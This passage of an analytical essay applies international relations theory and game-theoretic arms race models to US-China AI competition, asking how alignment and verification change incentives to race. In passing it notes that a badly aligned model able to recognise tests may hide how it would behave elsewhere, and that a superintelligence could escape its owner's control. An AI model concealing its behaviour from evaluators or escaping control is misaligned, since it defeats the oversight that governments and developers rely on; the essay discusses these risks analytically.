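3. No state can ever be certain what another intends.
4. States want above all to survive.
5. They think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate.

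In an interview published as *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer said that Waltz was wrong to think the first and fourth assumptions could produce competition for security without the third. If every state knew that the others were peaceful, the absence of a world government would not frighten anyone. AI strengthens the second assumption by giving states new ways to harm each other, but its larger effect may be on the third.

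Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, gave reasons for the third assumption in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a short 2015 policy brief from International Security. Intentions are private, and even in a democracy only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. States also have reasons to mislead, since an aggressor may act peacefully to lull its victims and a peaceful state may act tough to deter aggressors. Intentions can also change when new leaders take office or current ones change their minds. Rosato concluded that an intense security competition between the two countries would be practically unavoidable if China's rise continued.

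All of this applies to AI, though to varying degrees. An AI's goals, so far as it has any, are in a file that its owner could copy, hand over and run thousands of times, which should make them easier to inspect than the plans in a president's head. But nobody, including the owner, can yet read goals reliably from such a file. Perhaps nobody knows what an AI's goals are, whereas at least someone in a government knows its plans.

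Concealment is also more complicated with AI. A government may hide what it has ordered its AI to do, and a badly aligned model that can recognise a test may hide how it would behave elsewhere. An owner can keep a model from changing, which nobody can do with a government, and this is the one respect in which AI could be easier to trust. The advantage is small while laboratories replace their best models every few months.

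### From possible to probable

None of this means that a state must plan for the worst. Brooks identified three reasons neorealists give for doing so: a state can lose everything in a war, intentions are uncertain and can change, and a state's only real protection is its own defences. He accepted that these reasons could justify worst-case reasoning but denied that they required it. Britain's submarines carry enough nuclear warheads to devastate the largest American cities, and no American president can be certain what a future British government will want. Yet the United States does not arm against Britain, because it considers a British attack extremely unlikely.

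Brooks concluded that most of the explanatory power of Waltz's theory comes from its assumption that states reason from the worst case, rather than from the absence of a world government. He traced this assumption to an unstated belief that people are fearful by nature. Better inspection of AI would not change such a belief, because a government that treated any remaining doubt as decisive would still find some.

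Slenzok (2025) also challenges the theory's assumptions in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, arguing that three of the five are either untenable or too weak to support Mearsheimer's conclusions, depending on how one reads them. One of the three is the assumption about intentions. If it means only that states can never be completely certain of one another's intentions, it is true but leaves open how afraid they should be. The stronger reading, that states know nothing useful about one another, would give them more cause for alarm, but the British example suggests that it is false.

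Governments accept some risk for the sake of other goals. Brooks cited Britain in the mid-1930s, the Soviet Union in the late 1980s and Ukraine in the 1990s as states that put economic strength ahead of the fullest military protection. The British example also supports worst-case planning, since Germany did attack. Waltz could reply that states are free to ignore the worst case but may suffer for it. That reply defends the theory but makes it a poorer guide to what governments will do.

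American and Chinese AI policies in 2026 look more like trade-offs than minimax. If the US government had planned strictly for the worst case, it would not have let Chinese companies buy any advanced Nvidia chips, but it licensed sales of the H200. China would presumably have stopped its laboratories from publishing the weights of strong models, which American agencies can download and study. Both governments weighed a danger against money or influence. The further American chip restrictions in November show that the balance can shift, which also suggests that policy is set by weighing trade-offs.

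Brooks preferred a version of realism in which states respond to the probability of conflict, which varies with technology, geography and economic pressure. In this version, AI could ease or worsen the rivalry. The likelihood of an attack would be affected by Jervis's two conditions, whether attack is easier than defence and whether observers can tell them apart, and by how easily a conqueror could profit. Brooks noted that profiting from conquest is harder where wealth depends on knowledge-intensive industry than where it comes from mining and heavy industry. AI complicates this distinction because an invader could not easily put a laboratory's staff to work, but a thief could steal its model weights.

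### Whether peaceful states can reveal themselves

Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist, took a more hopeful view in his 1997 article *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing: Why Security Seekers Do Not Fight Each Other*. He argued that a state that wants only security can take steps that an aggressor would lose too much by imitating, and that other peaceful states can recognise it by those steps.

For this to work, an aggressor must lose more than a peaceful state does. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 units to any state. A peaceful state loses 5 units by giving up some weapon, because it had little use for it, while an aggressor loses 20, because its plans depended on it. Only the peaceful state will give the weapon up, so giving it up is good evidence of peaceful intent. If the aggressor lost only 8 units, both states would give it up and observers would learn nothing.

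Kydd's argument depends on evidence of this kind, and Rosato examined the main candidates and rejected them all. These candidates fare differently when the doubt is about an AI's goals.

| Evidence of peaceful aims | Rosato's objection | Value as evidence about an AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals and ideology** | Historians still dispute whether Imperial Germany wanted security or dominance | Low: a published specification states what the developer wants, which the model may not have learned |
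| **Democracy** | Leaders can use their authority and secret information to get their way | None directly: voters may restrain the owner but not the model |
| **Arms cuts** | Great powers rarely make large ones, because cuts leave them exposed | Fairly high: fewer chips limit what an AI can do, whatever its goals |
| **Defensive weapons** | The 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not agree which weapons were defensive | Low: one model serves both purposes |
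| **Joining institutions** | Powerful states can break the rules they helped write | Low: a promise binds the government at most |
| **Past conduct** | Leaders and circumstances change | Moderate for a frozen model in similar use, low for its successor |

The main difficulty is that the AI's owner sends the signals and makes the sacrifices behind them. If one government's AI obeys it and another's has a hidden aim that its government knows nothing about, both governments will believe their systems are safe and make the same sacrifices to prove it. Those sacrifices can distinguish honest governments from dishonest ones, but not a government that is right about its AI from one that is mistaken. Kydd's method therefore still works for judging the owner's restraint, but is much weaker for judging whether the AI obeys.

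Cuts in computing power partly avoid this problem because they work without revealing anyone's aims. If Rosato is right about arms cuts in general, they are also the signal great powers are least willing to send.

Several weak signals might add up to a strong one. Five independent clues, each 1.5 times as likely to come from a peaceful state as from an aggressor, would raise the probability of peaceful aims from 50 to about 88 per cent. Rosato's later chapter *Against Optimism* rejects the idea that combined clues can be dependable, and denies that present intentions are a reliable guide to future ones. The arithmetic counts against him when the clues are independent, but they often won't be, since one government writes the speeches, signs the treaties and decides which laboratory the visitors see. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied in *Correspondence* to the longer article behind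 Rosato's brief, but the dispute remained open.

Scholars have recently had a similar argument about China itself. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan asked in a 2025 article what China wants, drawing partly on its government's own statements. One letter in the exchange that followed (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) argues that China has become quicker to act and readier to take risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals have stayed the same. With AI, too, a government might correctly identify a rival's aims, see them hold steady for ten years, and still find that the rival did more to pursue them once it had better systems.

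### How a small doubt can spread

An arms race may not require worst-case reasoning. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that weigh probabilities correctly and are each very likely to be peaceful, yet both arm.

Two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons, or "race". Racing has a downside for each government, *c*, which covers money, domestic opposition and anything else its leaders dislike about it. Each government knows its own *c* but not the other's. A government gains *m* if it races alone and loses *d* if it is left behind.

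| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | −*c* | *m* − *c* |
| **Hold back** | −*d* | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival races, racing is better when its cost *c* is below (1 − *p*)*m* + *pd*. A government whose cost is below *m* races even if it is sure the rival won't. Baliga and Sjöström assume that such aggressive governments are rare. The others would prefer that nobody raced.

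The trouble starts because neither side can rule out that the other is one of the rare types. "Types" here means the kinds of government the rival might turn out to be, not a set of actual countries.

1. Aggressive types race.
2. That makes *p* slightly more than zero. A type that was almost indifferent, with a cost just above *m*, now does better by racing.
3. Each government can work this out about the other, so *p* rises again, and types with somewhat higher costs race too.
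4. The reasoning continues until it reaches a type that would still rather hold back, or until no types remain.

Whether this chain of reasoning stops depends on how the possible costs are distributed. Let *F*(*c*) be the probability that a government's cost is at or below *c*. Baliga and Sjöström prove that racing is certain if there are any aggressive types and *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost. They call this inequality the *multiplier condition*. It holds if low-cost types are common enough that each step of the reasoning always leads more types to race. If it fails and *m* is small enough, there is also a stable outcome in which many types hold back.

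This result explains why the hopeful and gloomy views can both seem right. Baliga and Sjöström compare their model with the one in Kydd's other 1997 article, *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, which has only two types of state, greedy ones and security seekers. If greedy states are rare enough in Kydd's model, security seekers have no reason to arm, because there are no intermediate types through which fear could spread to them.

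### A worked illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *m* is 0.05, *d* is 1, and a government's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. Then about 5.6 per cent of types are aggressive.

| Round of reasoning | Types race if their cost is below | Share of types racing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.103 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.158 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.217 | 24% |
| 8 | 0.487 | 54% |
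| 12 | 0.822 | 91% |
| 13 | above 0.9 | 100% |

More than nine in ten types would have preferred mutual restraint, yet all of them race, even though none has made a mistake or assumed the worst.

If costs are instead spread evenly from 0 to 2, the cut-off again starts at 0.05 but rises only to 0.074, then 0.085, and stops near 0.095, so about 5 per cent of types race. This case falls outside the model of Baliga and Sjöström, who assume that every cost is below *d*. Here half of the types have costs above 1 and would rather be left behind than race. These governments stop the chain because every government knows its rival might be one of them.

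The chain can also break in the original set-up. Suppose costs again run from 0 to 0.9 but cluster towards the top, so that *F*(*c*) is (*c*/0.9)². Only 0.3 per cent of types are aggressive and very few are nearly indifferent, so the cut-off stops at about 0.053. Universal racing is still a stable outcome too, because every type would rather race than be left behind, and which outcome occurs depends on what the two governments expect.

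For AI, the question is therefore whether either government could find racing worse than losing. It might, if it thought rushed development was likely to end in a disaster of its own making, or if it expected to live tolerably under a rival's lead. If both governments think the loser loses everything, *d* exceeds any plausible cost, and the first case applies if costs are spread evenly.

The change from one case to the other can be abrupt. With costs between 0 and 2, 9 per cent of types race when the loss from being left behind is 1.5. The share rises to 20 per cent at a loss of 1.8, 33 per cent at 1.9 and 100 per cent at 2. If governments believe public warnings that a rival's lead would be ruinous, those warnings may therefore do little harm for a long time and then a great deal.

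Partial verification also helps in only one of the two cases. Suppose each side sees an extra 10 per cent chance that the other will race whatever its leaders prefer, perhaps because they have lost control of their AI project. With costs from 0 to 2, this raises the chance of racing from about 5 to 21 per cent. An inspection that removed the extra doubt would bring the chance back down, and one that removed half of it would help somewhat. With costs from 0 to 0.9, everyone races with or without the extra doubt, so reducing it would achieve nothing. Shrinking the share of aggressive types would also achieve nothing unless that share fell to zero. With these costs, a government that weighs probabilities behaves like one that demands certainty.

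Worst-case reasoning still makes a large difference where costs are more widely spread. A minimax government compares the worst outcome of racing, *c*, with the worst outcome of holding back, *d*, and races whenever *c* is smaller. When costs range from 0 to 2, half of all types would race under this rule, ten times as many as under ordinary caution. Even a government that weighed the odds itself, but knew that its rival assumed the worst, would put *p* at 0.5 and race in about 26 per cent of cases. A state known for assuming the worst therefore endangers itself by making its rivals more likely to race.

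### Where the model fits AI badly

A government that builds weapons in this model never suffers the loss from being left behind. That is a reasonable simplification for battleships, if both sides can afford them, but a country may race to build advanced AI and still fall behind. Suppose each government thinks it has only an 80 per cent chance of keeping up if both race. Racing is then better when *c* is below (1 − *p*)*m* + 0.8*pd*. With costs from 0 to 0.9, racing now spreads to only a third of types, instead of all of them. A state that doubts it can keep up has less reason to try, although it may look for other ways to protect itself.

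A threatening rival can make a state back down or stand firm. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) studies a bargaining game in which toughness on one side encourages toughness on the other only if conflict would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, expecting a tough opponent is a reason to give way. War between the United States and China would do great damage, so fear of an actual attack might not make each side respond to the other with more toughness in the way that fear of falling behind does.

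The 2004 model also treats the two governments' costs as independent. This is plausible for weapons whose appeal depends on national politics or a leader's taste for prestige. The costs of racing in AI are probably somewhat correlated, because officials in both countries read the same research on its dangers. Baliga and Sjöström expected their result to hold despite such a common influence if governments still differed enough.

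A larger difference is that governments in the model choose only once, whereas AI development goes on for years and each side sees some of what the other does. Restraint could therefore build trust over several rounds, as Kydd supposed. But it can do so only if the other side can see it, and a laboratory that quietly holds back its best AI system is hard to distinguish from one that has nothing better.

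### What talking can achieve

Baliga and Sjöström also show that talk alone can stop fear from spreading, even though nothing binds either side to its word. This is surprising because even an aggressive government wants its rival to hold back, and so has a reason to sound peaceful.

Their solution depends on three groups. "Very tough" types, with the lowest costs, race regardless but claim to be doves so that the rival holds back. "Normal" types, with the highest costs, truthfully claim to be doves. "Fairly tough" types have costs in between and care most about matching the rival, so they announce that they are hawks. If both sides announce that they are hawks, both hold back, since each has shown that it is not one of the most aggressive. If one claims to be a hawk and the other a dove, both race. Two self-declared doves trust each other, so a normal type occasionally holds back against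 a very tough one that races, and suffers for it.

The talk works because it separates the fairly tough types from the doves. Fear of the aggressive types had spread to the peaceful ones through the fairly tough types. If aggressive types are rare enough, the chance of a race falls from certainty to almost zero.

In the worked example with costs from 0 to 0.9, solving the model's equations shows that talk raises mutual restraint from none to about 39 per cent of encounters. If the gain from racing while the other side holds back falls from 0.05 to 0.005, the figure rises to about 66 per cent. Talk can also fail completely, since both sides may ignore it. Still, these results count in favour of the dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026, even though neither side can check what the other's delegates say.

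Openness by one side alone might do more. Baliga and Sjöström show that fear spreads only when each government is uncertain about the other. If everybody knew how much one government disliked racing, then in the same example both governments could hold back in about 84 per cent of cases, provided each expected the other to. The two countries would not need to be equally transparent, and in practice they are not. But the government would have to reveal how much it dislikes racing, and opening its AI to inspection would not be enough, because an obedient model works equally well for a government that is reluctant to race and one that is eager to.

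All of these remedies require that a state gain little by racing while the other holds back. Baliga and Sjöström did not apply their results on communication to wars in which striking first brings a large advantage, because each side would then want to strike even if it expected the other to wait. The same limit applies to AI if a short unopposed lead is worth a great deal.

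## Racing between two sides whose AI is aligned

Governments can race because each is unsure how much the other dislikes racing. But even two governments that understand each other's interests perfectly may race if arriving first is worth enough and haste is not too dangerous. Good alignment makes haste less dangerous, so it could encourage a race.

### The RAND model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when this happens. In their model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses between a cautious pace and a faster one that neglects risks, without knowing what the other has chosen. One of them is certain to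 build AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*, a smaller benefit from adopting the technology later.

If both countries move at the same pace, each has an even chance of building AGI first. If only one hurries, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*, between 0 and 0.5. If either country hurries, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* when AGI arrives, whichever built it.

If its rival is cautious, a country that hurries raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This gain is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but hurrying also brings on the cost *c*. If the rival is already hurrying, the gain is worth the same, and both countries will bear *c* whether or not the country hurries. Hurrying is therefore always the better reply to a rival that hurries.

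The type of game depends on each country's best response to a restrained rival. If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If *c* is greater, it is a *coordination game*, in which each country does better by matching the other, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

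Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so the improvement is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. One country's average payoff then depends on *c* as follows.

| | *c* = 25 | *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cautious** | 60 | 60 |
| **It alone races** | 51 | 66 |
| **It alone is cautious** | 19 | 34 |
| **Both race** | 35 | 50 |

When *c* is 25, racing against a cautious rival lowers a country's payoff from 60 to 51. Restraint is still risky, because a country that is cautious while its rival races gets only 19. It should hold back only if it is at least 64 per cent sure that its rival will too. When *c* is 10, racing gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does.

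### How easy alignment can encourage a race

The two columns could describe the same countries before and after an advance in alignment. The advance would lower each country's payoff from 60 to 50 if both had been cautious before it, but raise it from 35 to 50 if both had already been racing.

In this model, racing leaves each country worse off by exactly *c* than mutual restraint would, so the race does less harm as haste becomes less harmful. With these numbers, the worst case is a *c* just below 16, which does real damage but is too low to deter either country from racing. Partial success in alignment could therefore be more troublesome than either failure or complete success.

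Alignment would not reduce *c* to zero, because Abraham and colleagues count in it the misuse of AI to make weapons and instability between great powers, as well as loss of control. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five ways in which AI could lead to catastrophe, only one of which requires misaligned AI. The others are deliberate misuse of an obedient system, preventive war, a cascade of social disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to systems that each do as their owners ask.

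If misalignment accounted for 12 of the 25 units in the example, solving it would leave 13, and racing would become the dominant strategy. If it accounted for 8, the remaining 17 would still keep restraint stable. So the effect of an alignment breakthrough depends partly on how seriously governments take dangers other than misalignment.

Easy alignment may also increase the prize. An obedient AI is more useful to a government, so better control probably raises *A* as it lowers *c*. Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as independent but acknowledge that a link between them could change what countries do.

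*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model, in which two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the hazard is low, always racing is an equilibrium for both firms, and two firms that are level on safety cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. The racing equilibrium remains even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI. The firms in the model can ignore harm to everyone else. A slowdown would be easier to sustain if they took any of that harm into account, as a government presumably would.

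There may be no dilemma when the risk of disaster is very low. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose safe development expect 59 points each. Two who always choose unsafe development each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding a private disaster, so they do better if the risk of disaster is below about 13 per cent. Both players then prefer to race and have no reason to negotiate.

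### Adding distrust of the rival's AI

The RAND model assumes that both countries have the same information and judge the benefits and dangers the same way. It leaves out distrust, since the country that comes second receives *B* regardless of which country comes first. A small extension, not in the RAND report, adds distrust by replacing the shared cost *c* with two other costs.

- *r* is the harm a state expects if its rival's unverified AI arrives first.
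- *o* is the cost of a state's own haste, which it bears only if it hurries and wins.

A state that hurries against a cautious rival wins with probability 1 − *x* and receives *A* − *o*. Otherwise it receives *B* − *r*. Had it been cautious, it would have had an even chance of *A* or *B* − *r*. Subtracting one average from the other gives the gain from racing:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B* + *r*) − (1 − *x*)*o*

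Against a rival that races, hurrying raises the chance of winning from *x* to 0.5, and the state bears the cost of its haste only half the time:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B* + *r*) − 0.5*o*

Keep *x* at 0.3 and *A* − *B* at 80, and let *o* be 25.

| Expected harm from the rival's AI | Gain from racing against a cautious rival | Gain from racing against a racer | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0 | −1.5 | 3.5 | Coordination game |
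| *r* = 30 | 4.5 | 9.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The technology is the same across the rows, so distrust alone has changed the game. It would do so even if both AI systems were aligned, both governments were peaceful and the true *r* were zero. Each government would then lose an average of 12.5, half of *o*, to avoid a danger that did not exist.

A government that weighs probabilities might set *r* at 30 if it sees a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 300. One that assumed the worst would set *r* at 300. In this example the game changes once *r* passes 7.5, so a 3 per cent chance of the same harm is enough to change it. Below that point, distrust still makes it harder to justify holding back. When *r* is zero, a government should hold back if it is at least 70 per cent sure that its rival will, but when *r* is 5 it needs to be at least 90 per cent sure.

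The incentive to race depends on which rival AI the government distrusts. Suppose it would trust a carefully built foreign system but expects a harm of 30 from a hurried one. It gains 9.5 by racing against a racer but loses 1.5 by racing against a cautious rival, so mutual restraint remains stable. Racing becomes dominant only when the government also fears the AI that a careful rival would build. Evidence that the rival is taking its time doesn't remove that fear, because a careful developer may be perfecting a system that obeys hostile orders.

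With these numbers, the first case is close to the boundary, where a little distrust has a large effect. Other values of *o* give different results.

| Cost of a state's own haste | With full trust | As *r* rises |
|---|---|---|
| *o* = 20 | Prisoner's dilemma | No change of game |
| *o* = 25 | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma above 7.5 |
| *o* = 40 | Caution is best whatever the rival does | Coordination game above 20, prisoner's dilemma above 60 |

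When alignment is easy, as in the top row, even two sides that trust each other will race, because the prize alone is worth the risk. In the bottom row, haste is so dangerous that only strong distrust can start a race. Alignment and verification therefore need to advance together. If alignment improves but verification does not, *o* falls and *r* does not, and two countries that had good reason to wait may no longer have one.

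The table also indicates when imperfect inspection is worth having. If inspectors lowered the expected harm from 30 to 18, racing would remain dominant with *o* at 25, but with *o* at 40 the coordination game would become one in which caution is always best.

### Slowing down and stopping

Distrust affects this calculation because a cautious rival might still build AGI first. In the RAND model, a state that shows restraint still builds AGI, but more carefully. If two governments agreed to stop development altogether, neither would have to fear the other's AI while the agreement held, however little it trusted that AI.

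The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* models this version as a game. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. A side that builds it alone gains *W* if it keeps control, but has probability *q* of losing control and suffering a catastrophe of size *D*. Its expected payoff is (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, so mutual restraint is stable when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 10 per cent. The harm of losing the race does not appear in this formula, so fear of a rival's AI cannot turn the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

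An agreement to stop therefore depends less on each side trusting the other's AI than an agreement to proceed with care. It would also be easier to verify, since inspectors would have to detect large projects instead of judging what a finished system might do. Distrust would return if one side suspected the other of building in secret, and the more a government feared the result, the less suspicion it could tolerate.

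The essay's argument is limited when both sides expect their AI to be aligned. If *q* is zero, building alone is worth *W*, and restraint is unstable whenever there is anything to win. A halt would then need some other shared danger to sustain it.

### The case for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) derive three reasons not to race from the two beliefs that usually motivate a race. They accept both beliefs: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

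1. A rival that saw a decisive advantage coming might attack to prevent it.
2. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and hurrying makes that more likely.
3. Whoever controlled such an AI could dominate their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

If these dangers are large, each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this a *trust dilemma*, another name for a coordination game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than 11 per cent sure that its rival will. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. The threshold is so low because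 they value mutual restraint much more highly than any other outcome. In the RAND example with *c* at 25, which is the same kind of game, a state would need to be 64 per cent sure.

The argument for restraint is weaker if both sides can align their AI, because the danger of losing control of it mostly disappears. The danger of being attacked by a rival remains and may even grow, since an obedient superintelligence is a more credible threat. But restraint then depends on fear of attack, which is an uncomfortable basis for stability. The danger of autocracy also remains, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner would suit an aspiring autocrat. It is less clear that this danger would restrain the leaders who make the decision, since those who expect to control the AI may not see their own increased power as a drawback.

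One of Katzke and Futerman's examples weakens their argument against racing when AI is aligned. If the United States saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if the United States did not, a government concerned only with national survival would build. Perfect alignment would reduce the 10 per cent to zero but would not change the 20 per cent. They reply that the 20 per cent could fall, because China would be less likely to build if it trusted the United States not to.

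Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a more cautious version of the same conclusion. They start with the payoffs that advocates of racing assume: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for being left behind. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters, and this order makes a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the value of racing alone to 3 and of mutual racing to 1, to account for the dangers of a race and doubts about the prize. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, because racing alone is now worth no more than mutual restraint. But racing is still the better reply to a side that races, and if the other side holds back, the tie gives a government no positive reason to do the same.

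Their doubts about the prize deserve more attention than the matrix, because they apply even if alignment is easy. A rival could steal the leader's model weights or sabotage its data centres, which would make a large lead hard to keep. Similarly, Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, responds to Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead by asking which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. In the RAND model, these are arguments for a smaller *A* − *B*. If *x* is 0.3, reducing *A* − *B* from 80 to 40 would lower the gain from racing from 16 to 8, and a *c* of 10 would then be enough to make restraint stable.

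Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They consider such certainty unrealistic. But under their own payoffs, a state should race even without that certainty, if it thinks its rival probably will.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds no such escape. It argues that a catastrophe that would strike both sides alike does not affect the choice between racing and waiting. The same is true in the RAND model when the rival is already racing, because *c* is then unavoidable. But in that model both sides can avert the catastrophe by holding back, so *c* can still deter a state from racing first. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a state that holds back can still expect to avoid the catastrophe.

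### Repetition, visibility and lagging behind

Countries choose their pace more than once. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a version in which both choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each might promise to stay cautious until the other speeds up, and to race permanently after that. Such promises can sustain restraint even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that speeds up gains an edge only until its rival responds.

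Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round of the earlier example, with *c* at 10 and no profits along the way. A state that hurries for one round before its rival notices gains 0.1 × 16, or 1.6, but loses 10 in the race that follows, so cheating leaves it worse off. If the rival took ten rounds to notice, AGI would have about a 65 per cent chance of arriving in the meantime. Cheating would then be worth 10.4, and restraint would collapse. Restraint would also collapse if AGI became more than 62.5 per cent likely to arrive in any single round, however quickly the rival noticed.

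Restraint has two weak points in this version. Outsiders can see a new data centre, but they cannot easily tell whether a laboratory has shortened its safety tests. The threat of future retaliation also deters less as AGI appears nearer, so restraint that seems solid today may fail near the end of the race.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repeated play than the earlier RAND paper. Root models the United States and China as players who would enjoy the highest economic growth if they cooperated but end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as do the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds shared risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the proliferation of dangerous systems.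 Both RAND papers thus find that a large enough common danger can support restraint. For countries with aligned AI, that danger would have to come mainly from misuse and proliferation.

The standard RAND model also gives the two countries equal chances, which the United States and China may not have. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows one side a head start. It suggests that a frontrunner may be able to pause while ahead, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. The experimental study of an idealised race found that falling behind drives unsafe development.

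Suppose that in a lopsided version of the RAND game, the leader wins 70 per cent of the time at equal speeds, 85 per cent if it alone hurries and 50 per cent if only the laggard does. With *A* − *B* at 80, hurrying against a cautious rival is worth 12 to the leader and 16 to the laggard. If *c* is 14, the leader would hold back if the laggard did, but the laggard would race even so, and the leader would then do better to race as well. These probabilities assume that haste helps the laggard more than it helps the leader. If a shortage of chips kept the laggard from speeding up, it would have less to gain from trying.

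### Whether the two countries are racing for superintelligence

American and Chinese companies are competing to build better AI, but this does not mean that their governments are racing to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country is racing if the main aim of its AI policy is to reach AGI before others. By that standard, a government can subsidise laboratories, buy AI for its army and want to lead the industry without racing.

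Washington often talks as if it were in an AI race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and the White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump has also proclaimed that whoever wins AI wins. But they point out that repeatedly loosening chip export controls does not fit a consistent policy of racing.

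Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and say Chinese officials do not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if they meant to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who describes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors are technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, that talent still moved between countries and that anyone could download many of the leading models.

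Other observers think China is pursuing a different goal. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that Beijing prioritizes cheap, downloadable models that it can export widely, because it believes the country with the strongest model may not be the dominant power. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, found that as of early 2025 the Communist Party treated AI as one priority among many and was interested mostly in particular applications. China's state media encourage this view. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) asks whether the two powers can compete without their rivalry leading to domination. This is weak evidence, since an official magazine would probably publish such an article whether or not the government was racing.

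The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in foundation models and hardware, is trying to speed up, and benefits when everyone else slows down. It also expects Beijing to ignore any limits it agrees to, as it says Germany did under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did under nuclear arms control. The point about incentives is serious, because a laggard does gain most when the leader pauses. But China could want to catch up without wanting to reach superintelligence first, and if cheating is likely, the remedy might be an agreement that both sides can check.

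Newer evidence weakens the claim that Chinese developers are not interested. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. By November that was hard to maintain about Chinese companies. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. American laboratories went through a similar stage, and opinions in the industry can change quickly.

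In the same month, by contrast, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may reflect the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. Still, leaders who believed the warning would assign *c* a high value, which makes restraint stable in the RAND model.

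China's behavior is hard to interpret because it has fewer advanced chips than it wants. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress to industry constraints as well as to Beijing's policy. A country that did not want to race would train fewer enormous models and concentrate on cheap, useful ones, as China does now, but so would a country that wanted to race and could not. If China obtained many more chips and still left the largest projects to others, that would be stronger evidence that it did not want to race.

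The public evidence so far suggests, on balance, that the Chinese state is not racing for superintelligence, though less clearly than in 2025, and a secret programme could prove that judgement wrong. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicted that the AGI race would intensify as the wider rivalry did. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could push China into one. Their warning makes most sense if the two countries are in a coordination game, where believing that the rival is racing is itself a reason to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, such talk would hardly matter because both would race anyway.

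## Why a lead in aligned AI can still look like a threat

The calculations about racing assumed that each state expects some harm if its rival's AI arrives first. Much of that fear is about AI that might escape control, but a state could still have reason to fear a rival's large lead even if it knew the rival's AI was perfectly obedient.

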